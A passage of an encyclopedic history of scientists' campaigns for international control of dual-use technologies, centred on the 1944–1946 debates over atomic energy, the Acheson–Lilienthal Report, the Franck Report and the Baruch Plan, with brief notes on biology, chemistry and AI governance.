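# Scientists and the International Control of Dangerous Dual-Use Technologies

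## Dual-use technologies and the idea of international control

Since 1944 scientists have campaigned for international control of dangerous technologies that they helped to create. The first were physicists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Others later sought controls on nuclear testing, biological and chemical weapons, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. Some lost their security clearances, passports or jobs, and a few lost their freedom.

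International control means that several states or an international body apply binding rules to a technology. Between 1945 and 1948, people used the phrase more narrowly, to mean the control of atomic energy. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period from 1944 to 1951, the question at the time was whether states could avoid an arms race and still share the benefits of the new energy source.

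### Dual use

A dual-use technology is one whose materials, equipment or knowledge serve both peaceful and destructive ends. Atomic energy is the standard case. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and a reactor that produces heat also produces plutonium. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) called the peaceful and military lines of work "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They were five consultants to the US State Department, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the only physicist among them. Historians usually call their work the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the chairmen of the two committees behind it. They thought the overlap meant that if a state merely promised to keep its atomic plants peaceful,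 its neighbours would have only its word to rely on.

In biology, a research finding can itself be dangerous. Around 2000, researchers in Canberra who wanted a contraceptive vaccine for mice added a single immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice, including many already vaccinated against mousepox. Anyone who read the result learned a possible way to make a related human virus more dangerous, though nobody knows whether it would work.

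The computing example is more recent. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, set AI software to search for toxic molecules. Within hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules it predicted to be far more toxic. These were only predictions, and a poisoner would still have to make one of the molecules. But the company's ordinary business was finding medicines, and it had to change little more than the goal of its search to find toxic molecules instead.

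Lawyers use the term "dual-use" more broadly. The European Union's definition, given in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers any item with both civil and military uses, so its list includes nuclear materials, lasers, avionics and computers. The scientists campaigned about a much smaller set of technologies, those that could kill very large numbers of people.

### Fissile material

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction used in reactors and bombs. In this reaction, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Uranium from a mine will not explode because too little of it is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that splits readily. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and 99.3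 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

One of the two main ways around this is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, explains that ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes of one element because they have the same chemical properties. An enrichment plant therefore has to exploit a tiny difference in mass repeatedly. The other way is to put uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Chemists can separate plutonium because it is a different element, but they have to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

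The plants that made fissile material accounted for some 80 per cent of the $1.9 billion spent on the Manhattan Project to the end of 1945, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). The uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 63 per cent and the plutonium works at Hanford 21 per cent. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists designed the bomb, took 4 per cent. Cost is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and the Americans inflated it by running several enrichment methods at once because they could not tell which would work. Still, Wellerstein also concludes from the German programme that producing fissile material was the main difficulty, since its scientists understood a good deal of the physics but never came near industrial production.

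Once a state has the material, it may need little time to make a bomb. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) into finished bomb components takes seven to ten days, if the workshops and the non-nuclear parts are ready. Starting from low-enriched uranium, it takes three to twelve months. IAEA inspectors plan around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these are planning figures, although people often read them as the minimum for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

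*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that the world held about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium and about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. The plutonium alone was more than 70,000 times the inspectors' 8-kilogram benchmark. Less than 8 tonnes of the uranium was under international safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether civilian material has been diverted to weapons.

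The difficulty of making fissile material made controls easier to design. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. It could come only from uranium, and on a large scale only through big plants, so inspectors had something to find and count. The mousepox experiment and the toxin search had no comparable bottleneck.

### Five forms of control

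International ownership requires the most of a state. An international body owns and runs the dangerous parts of the technology. The state gives up the right to do this work itself, hands over its plants and accepts foreign-run ones on its soil. The American plan of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority as the owner.

When national programmes are inspected, each state keeps its own plants but accepts verification, the process by which parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. The main example is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all fissile material in their peaceful programmes, and on the uranium and thorium used to make it, while Article IV affirms their right to nuclear energy. In practice, a government must declare its material, keep accounts of it,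 supply the design of a new plant before any material arrives and let inspectors in. These obligations do not apply to the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers because they had exploded a device before 1967. Those states volunteer a list of facilities, from which the IAEA chooses which to inspect.

The IAEA concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance, and it has no power to punish; its board can only refer a case to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five agreements, recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors confirmed the breach afterwards.

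A state that accepts a ban on a weapon must renounce it and destroy any stocks, but keeps the laboratories and factories that could make more. Bans differ in whether anyone checks compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate that can visit any member state and oversees the destruction of stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors revealed it. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification. The contrast between the two treaties partly supports this view, but they also note that Syria used chemical weapons despite the inspectors.

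Export control restricts the supplier, so it needs no consent from the country that wants the goods. The supplier's government must keep a list of sensitive items, license their sale and refuse some customers. Under the NPT, for instance, a state may not send fissile material, or equipment made specially for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. Under the EU's rules, as EUR-Lex summarises them, exporters must name the end-user and the end-use and keep records for five years. A researcher who emails controlled technical data abroad counts as an exporter. The weakness of export control is that it depends on agreement among suppliers. States coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of using that rule to block updates.

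Unlike the other forms of control, restraint by researchers places no legal obligation on states. Scientists decline to do an experiment, postpone it or keep the result to themselves. Sometimes they agree on a moratorium, a temporary halt. The government must leave them free to stop, which is a significant demand when it is paying for the work and wants a weapon from it. The restraint covers only the scientists who take part.

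Real agreements mix these forms. The NPT combines a prohibition for most states with inspection and an export rule. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares a non-proliferation regime, restrictions with verification, and an "International Monopoly". The last closely resembles the ownership plan of 1946.

### Security clearances

A security clearance is official permission to see secret information, which the issuing agency can refuse, suspend or revoke. In the United States, a federal agency has to sponsor the person for particular work, investigate their background and judge their character and trustworthiness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Even then, the holder may see only what the work requires, the "need to know". In nuclear work, a clearance also governs access to fissile material under the current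 rules in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*. If officials suspend a clearance, the holder can ask for a hearing but has to show why they should restore it. The clearance ends when the job or contract does. From 1947 the power to grant clearances for atomic work belonged to the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American programme.

A scientist who advises on secret weapons can do little without a security clearance. The adviser still knows the physics, but the size of the stockpile, the results of the last test and the intelligence about other countries' programmes are all secret, and cleared colleagues may not discuss them with someone who lacks clearance. An agency can therefore end a scientist's influence inside government by revoking the clearance, without bringing a criminal charge or affecting the scientist's university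 post. Losing the clearance also weakens the scientist in public debate, because officials can reply that the critic has not seen the facts. Scientists who keep their clearance are constrained in public debate too, because they have promised not to disclose the facts that might settle the argument.

### Timeline, 1944 to 2026

The dates for events in 1945 and 1946 come from Barnard and colleagues, Nuclear Policy 101 and the archive of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. UNAEC stands for the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, where states negotiated over international control. It is separate from the American AEC.

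- 1944: The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about control.
- June 1945: Chicago scientists, in the Franck Report, advise against a surprise atomic attack on Japan.
- August 1945: The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 15 November 1945: The American, British and Canadian leaders declare for international control.
- January 1946: The UN General Assembly creates the UNAEC.
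- 16 March 1946: Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues propose the Atomic Development Authority.
- 14 June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC.
- 19 June 1946: Andrei Gromyko puts the Soviet case to the UNAEC.
- January 1947: The AEC takes over the American programme.
- May 1948: The UNAEC reports deadlock.
- August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- April 1953: President Eisenhower orders investigations of all civilian federal appointees.
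- June 1954: The AEC decides against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance.
- July 1955: Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issue a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war.
- 1957: States found the IAEA; scientists from East and West hold the first Pugwash conference.
- January 1958: The chemist Linus Pauling gives the UN a petition against nuclear tests from over 9,000 scientists.
- August 1963: Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States ban all but underground nuclear tests.
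- 1 July 1968: The NPT opens for signature.
- April 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature.
- February 1975: Biologists meet at Asilomar, California, to set terms for genetic engineering.
- January 1980: Soviet authorities exile the physicist Andrei Sakharov to Gorky.
- 11 May 1995: The parties to the NPT extend it indefinitely.
- April 1997: The Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force.
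- December 2022: The US energy secretary annuls the 1954 decision on Oppenheimer.
- May 2023: Leading AI scientists sign a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
- November 2023: More than 20 countries, China and the United States among them, acknowledge risks from AI at a summit in Britain.
- 2024: The Council of Europe adopts an AI convention, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists among existing efforts.
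- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty that relies on locating and monitoring AI chips.
- February 2026: New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expires without a replacement, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records.

### The views and where they part

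Scientists never agreed on a remedy, and neither did the governments they addressed. Those who favoured international ownership thought no state could safely hold dangerous nuclear plants. Their American opponents preferred to keep their country's lead for as long as it lasted, while the Soviet government wanted a ban on the bomb before any system of control. Later campaigners settled for limited treaties on testing or safeguards that rival states might sign. Many biologists and chemists wanted to ban biological and chemical weapons but leave research unrestricted, and some scientists thought that scientists themselves had the first duty to show restraint.

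Some of the disagreements are factual. People still dispute whether the 1946 plan could have won Soviet agreement and whether inspectors could have enforced it. They also dispute whether governments punished scientists for their advice or because officials believed they were security risks, with Oppenheimer as the hardest case. It is also unclear how much the campaigns changed policies that governments had their own reasons to change. The newest disagreement is about whether lessons from controls that depended on scarce uranium and very large plants apply to AI software and chips.

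## The case for international ownership of atomic energy

The scientists who wanted an international body to own atomic energy argued that no country could keep the science secret, so rivals would build their own bombs within years. They also argued that no defence could protect a city from these bombs. They concluded that a country relying on its lead would end up in an arms race that left it less safe than before, and that only shared control could prevent this.

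Those claims support some kind of control, but they do not by themselves justify ownership. Niels Bohr used them in 1944 to argue for openness and supervision. The Chicago scientists who repeated them in 1945 had in mind rationing uranium ore or keeping accounts of it. The case moved to ownership in March 1946, when the State Department's five consultants concluded that inspectors could not police dangerous atomic plants in national hands.

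### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

Early in 1943 Bohr turned down a British invitation because he did not believe anyone could build an atomic bomb before the war ended, as Aaserud recounts in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (2006). He escaped from occupied Denmark that September, and in London he learned how far work on the bomb had gone. He joined the British team and spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos, already worrying about what would follow the war.

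Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quoted at length from the memorandum he had written for Roosevelt on 3 July 1944. He argued that the atomic project, though immense, had taken less effort than anyone might have expected, and that other countries could follow because the work kept revealing easier ways to make the materials. Unless states agreed on control in time, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. To prevent a secret competition, each state would have to open its industry and military preparations to the others, and Bohr thought no state would agree to this without a guarantee of common security.

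Bohr cared most about timing. He wanted the Americans and British to approach the Soviet Union while it was still an ally and before the bomb was ready. He thought the only way to learn whether a partner was sincere was to ask what it would concede. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he added that a later offer might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. Oppenheimer described Bohr's reasoning further in a 1964 talk, printed in Meade (2023), *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr did not expect the alliance to outlast the war and knew that openness would be very hard for the Soviet government, but he hoped that an early offer of partnership might change Soviet policy.

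Neither leader took this up. Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and Aaserud calls the meeting a disaster. Churchill spent it discussing other matters with Lord Cherwell, his science adviser, and seems not to have let Bohr finish. Bohr (1944) tried again six days later in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*. He pointed out that physicists everywhere knew the basic principles and that production was getting easier, but he was so deferential that a busy reader could miss this. He praised the friendship between Britain and the United States and never mentioned the Soviet Union.

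Bohr met Roosevelt on 26 August and came away greatly encouraged. About three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.) They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

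The suspicion rested on two contacts. The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Moscow, and Bohr had talked about the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt who had no security clearance. The letter was poor evidence of disloyalty, since Bohr had drafted his refusal with the British Secret Service. The conversation with Frankfurter did break the rules, although according to Aaserud, Frankfurter had shown that he knew of the project before Bohr mentioned it.

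Probably no one at Hyde Park knew what Bohr was proposing. A few days later Roosevelt asked Cherwell and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, whether they trusted Bohr. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) wrote that Bohr, as he understood him, wanted to disclose the bomb at once, threaten Germany with it, and have the British and Americans control it after the war and keep the peace. This was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to someone with Stalin's, and did not yet want to tell the world anything. Churchill might well have rejected that too, since in July 1945 he still opposed any serious talk with Stalin about the bomb.

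After Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible for the bomb had trouble finding out what the two men had agreed. They had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. The note to the text in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* records the request.

### The Chicago scientists

On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago on the government's plans for the bomb. Scientists there had worked out how to make plutonium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the briefing prompted a burst of activity. Nine days later a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck finished a secret report.

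In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) considered three ways the United States might stay safe without an agreement. It could try to keep its atomic knowledge secret, but Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. It could try to corner the uranium supply, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and could not be assumed to lack large deposits. It could also build more and better bombs than anyone else, but Franck and colleagues thought a larger arsenal would not protect the country from sudden attack, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand. They calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy all the industry and most of the population across 500 square miles or more.

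The only other protection they could think of was to scatter the people and factories of the big cities across the country. They admitted that the difficulties were staggering and raised the idea mainly to show the alternative to a treaty. Many officials came to share the fear behind it. By 1946, according to Nuclear Policy 101, these officials assumed that a Soviet Union with the bomb could attack at any time and that American air defences would fail.

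Some of this argument has held up well. Franck and colleagues estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Soviet spies at Los Alamos had helped, so the test showed how little secrecy protected the American lead, though not how fast a rival could have worked unaided. The committee also correctly predicted an arms race, but the war it expected to follow has not happened. Its argument was weaker here because it gave little weight to the chance that fear of retaliation would deter both sides.

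The committee is best known for opposing a surprise attack on Japan, which it feared would make international control harder to achieve. It doubted that anyone would trust a proposal to abolish the bomb from a country that had secretly built it and suddenly used it. Franck and colleagues preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They thought an early attack would be a mistake even if international agreement was hopeless, because it would start the arms race sooner. Wellerstein describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012) how military censors went over the text in ink, changing the committee's claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a "thousand" times.

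Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using the weapon, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. A scientist could want international control and still support the attack. The committee's Scientific Panel (1945), whose members were Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, accepted an obligation to use the bomb to save American lives. But it also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. Oppenheimer recalled that the Interim Committee agreed with this advice. At the Potsdam conference, however, Truman mentioned to Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

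Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, drafted a petition to the President. In the version of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he wrote that the scientists had until recently feared an atomic attack on the United States. In the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which 69 colleagues also signed, he conceded that the country might in certain circumstances have to use the bomb if Japan refused to surrender. He warned that the first nation to use it might bear responsibility for opening "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". He added that if rival powers then held such weapons without any control, every city would be under threat of sudden annihilation, but he did not say how control should work.

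Franck and colleagues had described two schemes for international control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no state ever had enough to enrich on a large scale, though this would also rule out atomic power. Or the board could allow unlimited production and keep exact records of every pound of uranium mined. Both schemes left the plants in national hands and depended on inspectors.

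### Why inspection alone would fail

Barnard and the State Department's other consultants began in January 1946 with the idea that inspectors could enforce a ban on atomic weapons. They tried for some time to design an inspection system that would provide security, but gave up. They concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in a ban policed only by inspectors.

Part of their reasoning was technical. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the bomb, along every possible route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also have to know as much as the people running the plants. An agency that only inspected would soon fall behind, and its staff could not look for a factory based on a principle they had never heard of.

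The consultants put more weight on the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that a single nationally run diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors, who would be foreigners, would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably even students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition.

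Rivalry between nations underlay all these problems. A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first, and each inspection would remind everyone that the neighbour was under suspicion. The consultants thought that inspection would fail, however ingenious its design, as long as nations competed with one another in running dangerous plants.

The consultants were making a forecast, since no foreign inspectorate had yet tried to monitor an atomic plant, and they based most of their argument about morale and resentment on their general experience of organisations. The IAEA has since inspected nationally owned plants in many countries without the collapse they predicted, although it has also missed secret ones, as in Iran. The consultants' point about purpose has held up better. Under a ban on national plutonium reactors, inspectors would only have to find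 a reactor, rather than work out what the state running it intended to do with the plutonium.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants wanted to take dangerous work away from nations, so they had to define it. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could be subtly altered to solve, one of the three problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon. The Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on this work.

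| Activity | Who could do it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Monopoly |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority | Monopoly |
| Making and extracting plutonium | The Authority | Monopoly, with the by-product power going to the host country |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Monopoly |
| Large power reactors that burn denatured fuel | Nations and private firms | Licence, leased fuel, design review and frequent visits |
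| Small research reactors | Nations and private institutions | Licence, leased fuel and light inspection |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone | No limits on grounds of safety |

Thorium is on the list because a reactor that starts with some uranium can turn thorium into bomb material. The consultants did not think the line between dangerous and safe was sharp, and they expected new discoveries to move it, so redrawing it would be one of the Authority's permanent jobs.

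The entry for large power reactors depended on denaturing, which means mixing a fissile isotope with another isotope of the same element so that the fuel still works in a reactor but is no longer much use in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes, just as it cannot enrich uranium. Franck and colleagues had mentioned the idea the year before, and the consultants used it to leave nations a real industry. They estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about another kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made its fuel, so nations and firms might run about half of all atomic power. If denaturing failed, the case for international ownership would survive, but the Authority would have to run nearly all atomic power and states would be giving up much more.

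The consultants cautioned that a state could remove the denaturant with a complex plant, though a smaller one than Oak Ridge. They also did not rule out that bomb designers might learn to use the denatured material as it was, though they thought this would take a very large effort. They estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

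Many readers missed the caveats. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said the whole plan depended on it. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, then gathered twelve of its scientists to correct the impression. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) gives their statement of 9 April. Two of the twelve, Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, had helped to write the original report. The group said that a control system based on denaturing alone would not be safe. A state would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had such a plant, it might need only some months. Other countries should therefore not count on even a year unless they were reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

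The shorter estimate looks right for uranium. Low-enriched uranium is "denatured" as the term was used in 1946, and for planning purposes the IAEA assumes that turning it into bomb components would take three to twelve months.

### What the Authority would do

The Authority's first job would be to take control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would own or lease every useful deposit, survey continually for new ones, and mine and refine the ore. It would also build and run the enrichment plants and the plutonium reactors, including those the United States already had. It would still own the fissile material after it left these plants. A country that wanted a power reactor would submit the design, obtain a licence and lease denatured fuel, and the lease would give the Authority's engineers the right to visit. The consultants hoped that the engineers would come mainly to give technical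 advice, and that they would learn more that way than they could by policing.

The Authority would do its own research, including research on bombs. The consultants argued that people knew very little about what atomic weapons might become, and that the body responsible for preventing them had to be the first to find out. They also thought that interesting work would attract able staff, which an agency that only did inspections could not. Some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority, much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies.

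Detection would change once the Authority did the dangerous work, because it would be illegal for anyone else to open a uranium mine or start building a plutonium reactor, whatever the stated purpose. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". They accepted that a state might hide one mine or building, but they thought a secret bomb programme would need so many large and peculiar undertakings, from the ore to the finished weapon, that the whole effort "should be impossible to hide".

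The consultants only sketched a procedure for inspecting a suspected secret site. The Authority would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, and if the judges found it adequate, they might ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. The consultants did not say what would happen if the government refused, and they admitted that the idea raised many questions.

According to Oppenheimer, Bohr was unhappy with the report for another reason, which was that it did not put openness at its centre. Oppenheimer half agreed, but he recalled that American military staff had seen that, in practice, no country could keep a military installation secret if foreign geologists and engineers could travel as freely as the plan required. He did not know whether an early approach of the kind Bohr wanted would have succeeded, and said that nothing in Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred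 of hope".

### If a state seized its plants

The Authority's plants would have to be located in individual countries. In 1946 the enrichment works, the plutonium reactors and the bomb laboratory were all in the United States, and the consultants conceded that other nations' only protection against these facilities was America's peaceful intentions. They wanted the charter to provide for a "strategic balance" of plants and stocks among countries. A host government could choose a site within its borders to suit its economy, but security would determine how the plants and stocks were divided among countries.

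If a country hosted an enrichment plant, a plutonium reactor and a store of fissile material, its army could seize all three and nobody on the spot could stop it. The consultants thought a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token" against the host's forces.

Other governments would know of the seizure almost at once, because the Authority's international staff would be under arrest or on their way home and its accounts from the three sites would stop. Nobody would need to prove what the seizing government intended, because the seizure itself would be the violation. If the same country had owned the plants and accepted inspection, it could have kept the reactor running lawfully while it removed plutonium a little at a time, and other governments might have argued for months over gaps in the accounts.

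Other states would then have to decide how to respond. Those with Authority plants on their own soil could take them over and prepare for atomic war themselves, so the aggressor would gain no monopoly. States could also use conventional forces against the aggressor, alone or together, before it had any bombs. The consultants did not prescribe a response, and Bernard Baruch added penalties when he presented the American plan that June. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, estimates in a passage on the Authority's organisation that a state would need "a year or more" after the seizure to make enough bombs to influence the outcome of a war.

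That estimate assumed that the Authority kept its stocks small and, as far as practical, denatured. It also covered the time needed to build a decisive arsenal, and a government that wanted to threaten one foreign capital would need far fewer bombs and might have them sooner. In their April statement, the twelve scientists had said that denaturing might delay weapons production by only months if a separation plant already existed. Under the strategic balance several countries would have one, and the army in this example might use the plant it had just seized to purify the fuel.

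The balance would also do little for countries without plants, which would have to rely on an ally that had one. The plan offered countries with plants a clear warning and a roughly equal start, but if the other governments responded only by taking over their own plants, they would be in an arms race. The consultants still thought this much better than the race already under way, in which a state could work in secret and strike without warning.

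### The transition and the existing bombs

The consultants expected the American monopoly to end whatever happened, and the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Their plan would probably speed up the loss. The United States would give up information, plants and weapons in stages, but it would have to share some of the information at the very beginning, because other governments could not judge a plan they did not understand. In the letter sent with the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) and his committee estimated that this first disclosure might save as much as a year for a country capable of arming itself within five years. They seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work so fast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years later, so the American lead was shorter than the committee supposed.

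The consultants were much vaguer about the bombs that already existed. They wrote that no nation would legally own atomic weapons once the plan was in full operation, and they listed the American stockpile among the things the United States would eventually have to discontinue or transfer to the Authority. They did not say whether the bombs would be dismantled or kept by the Authority, and they gave no date. Acheson's committee added that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs only "at some stage", not necessarily when negotiations began or even when the Authority opened.

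They deliberately left the order and timing of the stages open. The schedule might decide whether states accepted the plan, they argued, but it would not affect whether the plan worked once accepted, so negotiators could settle it later. They fixed only the beginning of the sequence, because the Authority could do nothing useful until it controlled the raw materials. A government without atomic bombs would therefore have to let foreign geologists survey its territory at the outset, and then wait for the United States to give up its bombs.

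## The case for keeping the lead, and the Soviet case for a ban first

American officials had a military reason for wanting to give up their bombs last. The US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, according to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for a congressional committee, and by the end of June it had only about 1.4 million left. The Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Vannevar Bush told Acheson's committee that if control came into force in a single step, the United States would hand over its main source of military power and leave the Soviet Union stronger.

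They also distrusted promises. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American plan, told the UNAEC in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), that states had tried renouncing weapons without guarantees before and had failed. The record on poison gas is more mixed. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that governments largely disregarded the Hague ban of 1899 on gas shells, but that the major powers mostly kept to the 1925 Geneva Protocol during the Second World War, although nobody could enforce it. By then, however, several of them had gas to retaliate with. If every state gave up its atomic bombs and one then cheated, no other state could retaliate in kind.

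The Soviet Union was so secretive that an American president who destroyed the bombs could not have known what it was building. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who wrote that between 1946 and 1954 a foreigner who was neither a diplomat nor a communist found it virtually impossible to enter the country. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

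None of this required the American lead to last. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, expected it to end in three or four years but still wanted a gradual transition. Other officials thought it would last much longer.

### How long the monopoly would last

Soon after the war, Truman's cabinet discussed whether to share atomic information with the Soviet Union. Clinton Anderson, the secretary of agriculture, wrote to Truman that the United States had no obligation to share it. Anderson doubted that the Russians could build a bomb and thought Americans had a unique genius for technology, according to the archive's summary of the letter, *Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). *Pages 56-57 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) records that the attorney general also opposed sharing and wanted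 Congress to take up the question.

In 1945, when the Interim Committee heard Bush and Conant's estimate that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build a bomb, General Groves said that twenty was much more likely. Conant called Groves's figure "highly unsafe". Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry and believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. The richest known deposit was at Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. The Americans had secured its output, and the mine was so secret that it no longer appeared on maps. By the 1950s, prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than anyone had thought.

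Few people were in a position to argue with Groves, because he had run the Manhattan Project on a strict need-to-know rule. The Chicago scientists who expected a short monopoly understood the physics, but they could only guess at what he knew about ore and foreign programmes. He kept this advantage after the war, as the Army ran the atomic programme until January 1947, he sat on Acheson's committee, and his wartime scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, took the same role under Baruch. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record Baruch saying on 22 August that his delegation had been depending on Groves to keep the Joint Chiefs of Staff informed of its work and to pass on their questions.

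Groves could not silence Bush and Conant, who knew most of what he knew and gave the same officials a much lower estimate. But those officials had no independent way to choose between the estimates. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, told Baruch that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. His evidence was that Conant had returned from Moscow with no facts about it. But the Soviet government was hiding its programme, so a visitor would have returned with no facts however much the Russians knew.

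The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Soviet spies had helped, but that does not excuse Groves's estimate of how long the monopoly would last, because keeping spies out of the project was part of his job. The physicist Herbert York, whom Wu quotes, at first thought espionage was the main reason for the Soviet success but later became much less sure. He pointed out that doing something a second time is always easier, even if all one knows is that it can be done.

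### What Baruch changed

Baruch was 75, rich and trusted by both parties. He got on badly with the people whose plan he had to present. He resented the publication of their report because he thought it made him a "messenger boy". They declined to work under him because they wanted to be free to criticise. He kept their central idea, the Authority, and made four changes.

- **Punishment.** States would agree in advance on penalties for five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority's work. Baruch thought the consultants had designed only a warning system, and Lilienthal admitted that they had, but replied that absolute security was unattainable.
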